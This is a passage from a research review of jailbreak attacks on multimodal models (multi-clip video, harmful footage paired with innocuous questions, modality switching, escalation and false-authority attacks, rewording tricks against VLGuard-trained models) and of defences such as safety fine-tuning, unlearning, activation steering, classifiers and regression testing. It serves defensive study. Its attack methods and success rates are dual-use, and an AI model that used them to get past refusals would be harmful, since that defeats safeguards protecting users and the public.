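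### Whether varied clips weaken refusal further

In *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (June 2026), Kang, Sun and colleagues tested whether variety within a video makes attacks more effective. They took 1,460 harmful questions from MM-SafetyBench and generated four two-second clips for each, showing different scenes related to the question. They made two versions of each video, one with the request written in the picture and one without writing, to accompany a typed request, for a total of 2,920 videos.

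Every request was part of a role-play prompt, so the results apply to a jailbreak, not to plain requests. A judge model scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful jailbreak. The table compares videos made of one clip with videos made of four.

| Model | Typed request | Request written in the video |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 50.8% → 68.7% | 69.0% → 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 71.7% → 81.1% | 79.8% → 82.3% |
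| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 43.7% → 57.6% | 74.5% → 76.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 55.5% → 57.4% | 72.4% → 73.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 59.9% → 64.0% | 63.8% → 67.6% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 46.2% → 58.1% | 64.0% → 65.3% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 59.0% → 62.7% | 64.1% → 67.1% |
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 66.6% → 66.9% | 49.9% → 50.7% |

The success rate rose in all 16 comparisons, but by less than five percentage points in 11 of them. The number of clips also changed how two Qwen versions compared on typed requests, with Qwen3-VL 8B doing worse than the older Qwen2.5-VL 7B with one clip but better with four. Among closed models, the success rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 34.3% with one clip to 41.3% with five when the request was written in the video, but barely changed when it was typed. The rate for GPT-5 mini stayed between 22.7% and 26.5%, with no steady trend.

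Adding clips to a video also makes it longer. To separate the effect of length from that of variety, Kang and colleagues tested a single clip repeated, a still video showing only the written request, and a set of frames supplied as separate images. The request was written in the picture each time. Except in the first row, the inputs were as long as four clips.

| Input | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen3-VL 8B | InternVL3.5 8B | LLaVA-Video 7B |
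|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clip, played once | 69.0% | 72.4% | 64.0% | 49.9% |
| The same clip four times | 63.8% | 54.7% | 45.3% | 28.4% |
| Four different clips | 80.3% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 50.7% |
| Still video of the writing | 67.5% | 72.7% | 64.9% | 39.5% |
| Frames as separate images | 50.5% | 58.0% | 46.7% | 32.8% |

Four different clips worked better than one repeated clip on every model, which the team takes as evidence that variety weakens refusal. However, playing a clip four times instead of once reduced the attack's success by 5 to 22 points without changing the variety, so something else about repetition must have made the attack less effective. That effect probably explains much of the gap between repeated and varied clips. Variety clearly helped the attack on Qwen2.5-VL, but on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 a still video of the writing worked about as well as four different scenes.

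There is better evidence that the video format matters. Supplying frames as separate images lowered attack success by 15 to 30 points compared with supplying four different clips. The models could often detect the problem in a single frame. When the team had each model check one random frame for safety before it received the video, average attack success fell from 67.3% to 17.4%. The team reports no results for harmless videos, so this check may block many of those too.

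### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that detects harm in a video frame may still help with it. In *V-DEAL* (July 2026), Zhang, Fu and colleagues studied this gap by testing six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,020 videos from Video-SafetyBench and two other benchmarks, using eight frames from each video. To separate the effect of harmful text from that of harmful footage, they asked an openly harmful question and a harmless-sounding one about each video, both with and without the video. GPT-4o-mini classified the replies. These are the averages for the six models.

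| Input | Harmful reply | Refusal | Safe reply, no refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful question, no video | 14.2% | 77.0% | 8.8% |
| Harmless-sounding question, no video | 12.4% | 41.5% | 46.2% |
| Openly harmful question with video | 35.8% | 53.1% | 11.1% |
| Harmless-sounding question with video | 48.3% | 14.2% | 37.4% |

Adding the video more than doubled harmful replies to the openly harmful questions, even though these questions were clear without it. Five of the six models gave harmful replies most often when harmless-sounding questions came with harmful footage. The exception was MiniCPM-V 4.5, which gave harmful replies to 64.2% of openly harmful questions with video and 55.2% of harmless-sounding ones.

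Qwen2-VL refused 91.3% of harmless-sounding questions asked without a video, compared with 83.0% of openly harmful questions. The higher figure is hard to interpret because many of those replies may only have pointed out that there was no video.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the models had failed to understand the footage. They asked each model to label the setting, any weapons, physical contact and the number of people. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 96%. A further test on 300 videos is more relevant, because counting people is a poor test of recognising danger. In that test, the models identified the harmful intent at least partly correctly 89.9% of the time.

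If that rate held for all the videos, the models would have failed to recognise the intent in only about 10% of them. At least 38% of the replies would then have been harmful even though the model could recognise the harm. However, in the sample prompt for the labelling task, the team told the model that the video came from a harmful-content benchmark. A model may recognise danger when told to look for it but miss it when answering an ordinary question.

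The team calculated a refusal direction for each layer of each model. Their method was similar to the one Arditi and colleagues used for text, but it compared inputs that led to refusals with inputs that did not. These inputs came from separate tests with text and images. For each video request, the team then measured how far a layer's activity pointed along that layer's refusal direction, and averaged the results over the four layers that best separated refusals from other replies. A higher score means the activity was more like the activity before a refusal. The scales differ between models, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

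| Model | Harmless-sounding, no video | Harmless-sounding, with video | Openly harmful, no video | Openly harmful, with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | −0.06 | −0.15 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | −0.11 | −0.13 | 0.01 | −0.12 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −8.1 | 10.8 | 42.0 | 49.3 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 4.2 | 9.7 | 23.9 | 16.9 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | −19.3 | −0.2 | 3.7 | 30.2 |
| InternVideo2.5 8B | 18.2 | 20.7 | 30.9 | 27.3 |

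Adding harmful footage to the harmless-sounding question raised the score in four models, though by less than using openly harmful words did, and lowered it in the two Qwen models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models recognise visual danger but that the resulting refusal signal is too weak.

The direction does contain information about refusal of video requests. On a separate set of replies, it distinguished refusals from other replies with a score of 0.85 to 0.96, where guessing would score 0.5. This does not show that the direction causes refusal, because the team did not strengthen or remove it to see whether the replies changed. Arditi and colleagues did run that test with text.

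The score also does not track refusal across some conditions. For openly harmful questions, adding video raised InternVL3.5's score from 3.7 to 30.2, yet its refusal rate fell from 82.7% to 53.1%. The team did not test harmless videos, so the change in score could come partly from adding any video, whatever its content, just as adding a blank image changed refusal in the tests described earlier.

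The team also tested a system prompt that told the models to summarise the visual evidence and consider it with the question before deciding whether to answer. On half the videos, harmful replies averaged 0.8%, compared with 48.3% originally. The models may have recognised the harm in the original test without using it, or the prompt may simply have made them more cautious. When the team added eight worked examples, InternVideo2.5 refused every request, but the test included no harmless videos, so it is unclear whether the model would have refused those too.

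Poor recognition is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the harmful replies, but the evidence does not show that a weak refusal signal caused them.

### The same words in different inputs

Omni-SafetyBench, another source of the V-DEAL videos, tests the same harmful content in many combinations of inputs. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to conversations. Its software can turn a written request into synthetic speech, a picture of the words, or a video that combines the two.

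The team first sent 200 harmful requests to six models in every form each model accepts. The table shows the share of requests refused. In the last column, the model received the picture and sound as separate tracks.

| Model | Text | Audio | Image | Video | Video, separate tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | – | 96% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 96% | – | 71% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 93% | 94% | 91% | 90% |
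| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 95% | 96% | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99% | 99% | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97% | 95% | 97% | 94% | 98% |

Most models refused nearly as often in one form as in another. GPT-4o refused only 71% of image requests, but none of its valid replies complied fully. The team did not count empty replies as refusals, even when a provider's filter had caused them. Qwen2.5-Omni's drop from 99% in text to 92% in video is unlikely to be due to chance.

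MUSE's results differ sharply from V-DEAL's because the model in MUSE can read or hear the full harmful request, whereas V-DEAL's most damaging combination left the harmful words out of the question and showed the harm as a scene in the video. Refusal learned from text seems to carry over much better to words in another form than to harm that a model must infer from footage.

On single requests, Gemini 3 Flash's refusal rate was equal to Gemini 2.5 Flash's or up to three points higher, whatever form the request took. Qwen3-Omni refused text and audio requests less often than Qwen2.5-Omni, but refused image and video requests more often. The differences were larger when GPT-4o wrote text attacks over as many as ten tries or turns. The next table shows full compliance first, then full or partial compliance.

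| Type of attack | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation | 50 / 84% | 27 / 83% | 20 / 67% | 34 / 79% |
| Repeatedly rewritten single prompt | 93 / 98% | 67 / 95% | 79 / 99% | 82 / 98% |
| False authority and urgency | 31 / 45% | 9 / 22% | 72 / 80% | 25 / 28% |

Gemini 3 Flash complied fully much less often than its predecessor, but gradual escalation still drew at least partial help from it about as often. Qwen3-Omni resisted pressure far better than Qwen2.5-Omni, but it resisted gradual escalation less well. In a sample, people confirmed only 58% of the judge's full-compliance labels, so the second figure in each cell is more reliable.

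Wang and colleagues then changed the form of the input from turn to turn during the escalation and pressure attacks. Among escalation attacks that fully succeeded, those that switched forms took fewer turns on average against all six models. For example, the average fell from 5.8 to 4.5 turns for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 6.7 to 6.5 for Qwen3-Omni. In the pressure attack, switching forms took fewer turns against two models and more against three, and neither version fully succeeded against Claude.

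Counting only successful attacks can make switching look faster than it is. Suppose four attacks succeed at turns 3, 5, 7 and 9, an average of 6. If switching makes the last attack fail and leaves the others unchanged, the average falls to 5, though no attack became faster. In the actual results, switching lowered the share of escalation attacks that succeeded fully from 28.5% to 24.0%. When the team included the failed attacks, it found no evidence that switching led to success sooner or more often.

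None of the 24 comparisons of success rates showed a reliable benefit from switching. After correction for multiple tests, the only significant difference was a fall in the pressure attack's success rate on GPT-4o, from 27% to 16%. Changing the model that wrote the attacks had a much larger effect. On 50 of the requests, using text alone, the average full success rate of gradual escalation rose from 25% to 69% when DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4o.

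## Ways to keep refusal consistent across inputs and versions

A developer can train the model on the new kind of input, correct its internal activity while it runs, or check inputs and replies outside the model. These remedies usually make the chatbot refuse more harmless requests, respond more slowly or lose some ability. Each new version can also undo them.

### Safety examples in the new modality

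The most direct remedy is to train the model on harmful requests in the new form, paired with good replies. Zong and colleagues did this for images with the VLGuard data set. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images wrote about 3,000 instructions and replies for 2,000 pictures. Each harmless picture came with one harmless and one harmful instruction, so the model could not tell from the picture alone whether to refuse. Each harmful picture came with one instruction and a reply explaining why the picture was unsafe.

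The team then fine-tuned finished models on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this took less than an hour on two GPUs. The first three columns of results show how often the model failed to refuse harmful requests, and the last shows how often it refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

| Extra training data | FigStep pictures | Harmful pictures | Harmless pictures, harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
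|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 72.6% | 87.5% | 8.8% |
| Text-only safety data and ordinary examples | 87.0% | 56.6% | 85.1% | – |
| VLGuard and ordinary examples | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 19.2% |
| VLGuard alone | – | 0.0% | 0.5% | 58.4% |

Training on VLGuard almost eliminated the failures, while text-only safety data made little difference in two of the three image tests. Including ordinary examples kept over-refusal down, though LLaVA still refused 19.2% of the harmless requests. That was more than twice as many as before but fewer than the 26.0% refused by Vicuna, the language model it was built on. The side effects can be worse in other models; according to *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025), VLGuard training made InternVL2-8B over-defensive and noticeably less helpful.

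An attacker who has studied the training data can get around much of this protection. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, found that more than 80% of VLGuard's harmless questions contain the same question word, while certain other opening words appear mostly in questions whose sample replies are refusals. The fine-tuned LLaVA had learned to rely on these words. When they reworded harmful questions to begin with the "safe" word, attack success rose from near 0% to 29% with one try and to almost 90% with many. Rewordings without that word still failed. Opening a harmless question with a word linked to refusal often made the model refuse it. Zong and colleagues also tried images computed from the models' weights, which made the VLGuard-trained models more harmful, though still safer than the original models.

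Good examples are harder to make for video. *SafeVid* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) built its examples from text descriptions of 12,377 videos. Three models described each video, and GPT-4 merged the descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Pro then wrote questions meant to draw unsafe replies. For each question, the team used a reply from LLaVA-NeXT-Video as the worse example. GPT-4 wrote a better one from the description and a set of safety guidelines, which asked for an explanation of the risks and safer alternatives instead of a bare refusal.

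The team trained on about 350,000 such pairs with direct preference optimisation. Let Δ(*y*) be the log-probability of reply *y* in the model being trained, minus its log-probability in the original model. For each pair, training minimises

−log σ(β[Δ(better reply) − Δ(worse reply)]),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model moves from the original. The loss falls as the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one.

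The training raised the rate of safe replies to new videos and questions from 54.0% to 96.4% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 77.0% to 95.9% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. On questions that people had rewritten to disguise their intent, the rates rose from 46.2% to 85.9% and from 59.8% to 89.8%, respectively. The training also raised LLaVA-NeXT-Video's rate of safe replies to written requests, from 74.7% to 94.0% on the everyday harmful questions in HarmEval, but only from 1.0% to 22.7% on StrongREJECT's jailbreak questions.

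The loss of ability was small. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's average reasoning score on a general video test fell from 1.14 to 0.99, while its perception score rose from 0.98 to 1.11. The effect on over-refusal is less clear because the test sets did not include harmless video requests chosen to sound dangerous. The people who disguised the questions worked from the automatically written ones and did not adapt them to the trained models' weaknesses.

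### When training in text is enough

Safety data are expensive to produce for each modality, but two studies suggest that text data alone can sometimes be enough. Both used unlearning, which trains a model to avoid harmful replies as well as to refuse. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) found in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* that after unlearning on text alone, attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time, with or without an image. Adding images to the training data brought no benefit and took up to six times as much computing.

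Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested this on three older models that connect images to the language model in different ways. For a harmful request *x*, a harmful reply *y*ₕ and a refusal *y*ᵣ, they minimised

L = −0.5 × CE(*x*, *y*ₕ) + CE(*x*, *y*ᵣ) + KL.

CE is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives a reply a low probability. The first term makes the harmful reply less likely and the second makes the refusal more likely. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model on harmless questions, and it penalises changes in how the model answers them.

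After this training on text, FigStep's success rate fell below 5% on all three models. On LLaVA it fell from 86% to 1%, whereas Zong and colleagues' text-only training had left it at 87.0%. The methods may explain the difference. Sample refusals teach a model how to respond to certain written requests. Unlearning also makes harmful replies less likely, which are text whatever form the request takes. But Balaji and colleagues checked the usefulness of these models only on text questions, so some of the apparent gain could come from the models refusing harmless pictures too.

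The protection was also limited. The team made 90 new pictures of harmful writing in 11 styles, and the three models failed to refuse 57.7% to 69.2% of them, as measured by phrase matching. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, rated 16.3% to 39.4% of the replies harmful. The true rate may lie in between, because phrase matching counted garbled replies as successful attacks, while Llama Guard missed 74% of the harmful replies that people found in unlearned models' output.

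The team's remedy, CrossInf, uses a small sample from the other modality to find the parts of the model that most affect that modality, then restricts unlearning to those parts. After this training, Llama Guard flagged none of the replies to the 90 pictures as harmful. Phrase matching gave failure rates of 47.1% for LLaVA, 13.5% for InstructBLIP and 3.8% for IDEFICS, but the team had chosen the setting that did best on these same pictures. With the settings from its other experiments, the rates were 62.5%, 63.5% and 22.1%, which left InstructBLIP worse off than after ordinary unlearning, where its rate was 57.7%.

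Unlearning carried over less reliably from images to text than from text to images. After LLaVA and InstructBLIP underwent unlearning on images alone, Llama Guard still classified 13.9% of LLaVA's replies to written requests as harmful, compared with 2.8% of InstructBLIP's.

Refusal training on text alone is most likely to be enough when the harmful content is in words that the model reads or hears accurately, as in MUSE's plain requests. When the harmful content is a scene in an image or video, or the writing can take unfamiliar forms, a developer also needs training examples in the new modality.

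### Correcting the model while it runs

ShiftDC, Zou and colleagues' correction for the image shift described earlier, also needs no retraining. It removes only the part of the shift that points towards "safe", so the model keeps the visual detail. The next table compares ShiftDC with two simpler methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. MM-Vet is a test of general ability with images, and a higher score is better.

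| Remedy | MM-SafetyBench attacks, scene and writing | FigStep attacks | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 62.4% | 30.5 |
| Caption in place of the image | 48.8% | 9.7% | 25.4 |
| Cautious prompt | 45.8% | 12.4% | 27.2 |
| ShiftDC | 43.6% | 8.5% | 30.4 |

ShiftDC gave slightly more protection than the simpler methods and preserved almost all of the model's ability. It can only restore refusals that the language model would give in text. The remaining average attack success rate of 43.6% looks high because it includes topics such as legal advice, on which LLaVA rarely refuses even typed questions. On illegal activity, attack success fell from 78.3% to 7.2%.

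To check for false alarms, the team asked four models to classify ordinary requests as safe or unsafe. ShiftDC raised the share wrongly classified as unsafe by at most 1.6 percentage points. This is encouraging, but ordinary requests are an easy test of over-refusal. The method also adds delay, because the model must write a caption and process it before replying. Zou and colleagues tested only standard attacks. An attacker who knew about ShiftDC could look for a harmful picture that the model describes as harmless, since the correction relies on the caption to reveal the danger.

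Another approach is to strengthen the refusal direction. D'Incà and colleagues, who did this in the image and video tests described earlier, adapt the strength to each input and need no harmful images or videos to set up the method. The model still refuses some harmless requests, and the method may fail if the language model has only a weak refusal direction.

*SARSteer* (2025) adapts the idea to speech. It adds refusal text to a spoken request and measures how the model's activity changes. It then removes the part of that change that overlaps with activity for harmless requests, and adds the rest during the reply to make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests.

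A cautious system prompt does something similar, but more crudely. Zou and colleagues found that such a prompt moved activity towards "unsafe" for both harmful and harmless requests, which could explain why it causes over-refusal. The speech experiments below measure both effects.

### Turning the input into text

A developer can also check the model's inputs instead of changing the model. The easiest check is to convert the recording or picture into text and run an existing text filter on it. This helps against attacks that change only the voice, because an accurate transcript is the same whoever speaks.

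A filter that reads only the transcript cannot catch danger in the speaker's tone or background sounds. It may also miss adversarial noise that affects the model but not the speech recogniser. Image captions have similar gaps, and captions of separate video frames can lose the order of events.

The evidence on whether describing images in text makes models safer is mixed, probably because the danger is in different places in different tests. In *SafeMT* (2025), a study of conversations about images, replacing the pictures with detailed descriptions made every model safer except Llama 3.2 90B Vision. In *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), captions did not help two of three models and improved the third by only about 4.75%. The danger in that benchmark is often in fine visual details, which captions tend to miss.

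The model also has to use the description. *MCBench* (2026) replaced sounds with written descriptions and kept the images. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni 7B then judged safety more accurately, while two smaller models did worse.

### Classifiers for images and audio

Some classifiers take in the picture or sound directly, so they do not depend on a transcript. Researchers usually report their accuracy as an F1 score,

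F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful and *R* is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The largest classifier in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) averaged 79.7% on seven tests with images and text, 4.1 points above the best earlier system with complete results. It also averaged 83.7% on four text-only tests, although its training data contained no text-only examples.

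Audio seems to be harder. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a single classifier for text, images, video and audio. Its F1 score on audio was 64.6% when its training included audio and 65.1% when it did not, so the audio examples apparently did not help. Leaving out text made the audio results worse. Since the audio test was a spoken version of a written one, this is another sign that safety training in text carries over to speech.

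A classifier with a good F1 score can still flag many harmless requests in everyday use. Suppose a classifier flags 80 of 100 harmful requests and 20 of 100 harmless ones, which gives an F1 score of 80%. If only 1% of 10,000 real requests are harmful, it will flag 80 harmful requests and 1,980 harmless ones.

### Protection and cost in speech

Feng and colleagues give the clearest comparison of the protection and drawbacks of audio defences. They tested two defences on the ten open models from their attack study and reported rates averaged across those models. One defence, VoiceShield, uses a classifier built on the Whisper speech recogniser to block recordings before the model replies. The other is a cautious system prompt.

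| Spoken request | No defence | VoiceShield | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no attack | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreak prompt read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request inside a story or role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request among harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Voice changes, best of 20 | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Signal edits, best of 20 | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
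| **Harmless requests refused** | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield stopped nearly all the jailbreak prompts read aloud but hardly any of the attacks that searched for an effective voice. An attacker with 20 tries succeeds if the classifier misses just one harmful version and the model answers it. The prompt worked better than VoiceShield against every attack except the jailbreaks read aloud, but with it the models refused almost half of the harmless requests. Only 2 of the 200 harmful and harmless requests got an answer from all ten models, compared with 23 with no defence.

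The two defences cause a similar number of wrongful refusals for each harmful request they stop from succeeding. On average across the six kinds of harmful request, VoiceShield prevented 8 successes per 100 requests and caused about 14 additional refusals per 100 harmless requests. The prompt prevented 18 and caused 29. If harmful and harmless requests are equally common, both defences cause about 1.6 or 1.7 wrongful refusals for each success they prevent. Harmless requests are far more common in a real product, which would raise that ratio, although everyday questions may trigger fewer refusals than the benchmark's.

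Delay was a smaller problem. VoiceShield took 0.14 seconds to check a request, but saved time overall on refused requests because the model did not have to write a reply. The prompt also sped up replies, mainly by making them shorter.

Feng and colleagues ran the 20-try attacks against the defended models, so the results give some idea of what a persistent attacker could do. But they did not test attacks designed to defeat either defence, or attacks that use access to the model's weights.

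### Live safeguards in GPT-Live

GPT-Live speaks while it listens, so OpenAI checks both the user's speech and the model's reply during the conversation instead of waiting for a finished transcript. When the system detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer the reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show sources of support in text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call. For biological and chemical risks, automated monitors can also make the service worse for people who repeatedly misuse it, and OpenAI can take action against their accounts.

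This range of responses could make false alarms less disruptive, because steering a harmless conversation interrupts it less than ending it does. A live check can still come too late if the model has already said the harmful words aloud.

OpenAI designed these safeguards to be on a par with those for its text models, but it does not report how many harmful replies they stop, how often they interrupt harmless conversations or how much delay they add. Its testers tried topics such as childlike voices and distorted audio with the safeguards outside the model switched off, so their results help assess the model but provide little evidence of whether someone who understood the live checks could avoid them.

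### Keeping refusals through the next update

Developers need to retest these remedies whenever the model changes. They can keep a classifier that processes raw recordings, but they have to recalculate a correction such as ShiftDC for new weights because it depends on one model's internal activity.

Developers can detect lost refusals with a regression suite, a fixed set of past failures that they rerun before each release. For voice, OpenAI collected cases that Advanced Voice Mode had handled badly and ran both the old and new models on them. It tested the latest version of each old model instead of reusing scores from launch, which avoids attributing changes from an earlier unannounced update to the new model.

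Running a test suite can reveal a decline between versions but does not prevent one. GPT-Live-1 scored lower than its predecessor on emotional reliance, and OpenAI released it after finding that the difference was not statistically significant. Developers should therefore decide before testing how large a drop in score would delay a release, and use enough prompts to detect a drop of that size.

A developer can store each past failure as text, speech, a picture and a video, wherever the request makes sense in that form. It should also keep the original recording or picture, since a synthetic copy may lose what caused the failure. Each harmful request needs a similar harmless one, or a model that refuses everything will pass. The developer then runs the old and new versions of the model several times on every form and looks for individual requests that the old version refused but the new one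 answers.

Training can make a model less likely to lose its refusals. The simplest method is to include safety examples in each update. When Zong and colleagues mixed the safety dataset VLGuard into LLaVA's image training, it made up about 0.3% of the data, yet the FigStep attack's success rate fell to zero. Roh and colleagues chose ordinary training recordings that an encoder represented as least similar to harmful ones, which kept attack success near zero in their audio models. This method needs no refusal examples, but it excludes harmless material that the model may need to learn from. Neither team tested its method against an attacker who knew how the data had been chosen.

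A more direct method penalises changes in replies that the old version got right:

L = L(new task) + λ Σ KL(*p*(old) ‖ *p*(new)).

The sum covers only requests that the old version handled well, so that training doesn't preserve its mistakes, and λ controls how strongly training penalizes change. Balaji and colleagues used a similar penalty on harmless questions, but it did not always work. When IDEFICS was trained to unlearn harmful behavior using harmful images, its accuracy on ordinary image questions still fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Little public evidence shows how well such a penalty would preserve refusals between commercial versions.

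Once a developer has trained a model on the test prompts it failed, a high score on the same test may only show that the model has learned those prompts. The LLaVA model trained on VLGuard refused nearly all the harmful questions in VLGuard's own test set, then failed on many of them when one word changed. Developers therefore need to test with prompts they haven't used in training, preferably from a different source, and replace those prompts after using them to fix a model.

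The fresh set also has to be large. If a model passes all *n* prompts, its true failure rate is probably below about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Passing 300 spoken requests would suggest a failure rate below 1% for similar requests, but the result would not apply to pictures.

Even new prompts are a weak test if their writers know nothing about the defence. The UK AI Security Institute's testers knew something about GPT-5.6's defences, and they jailbroke the model in every round.
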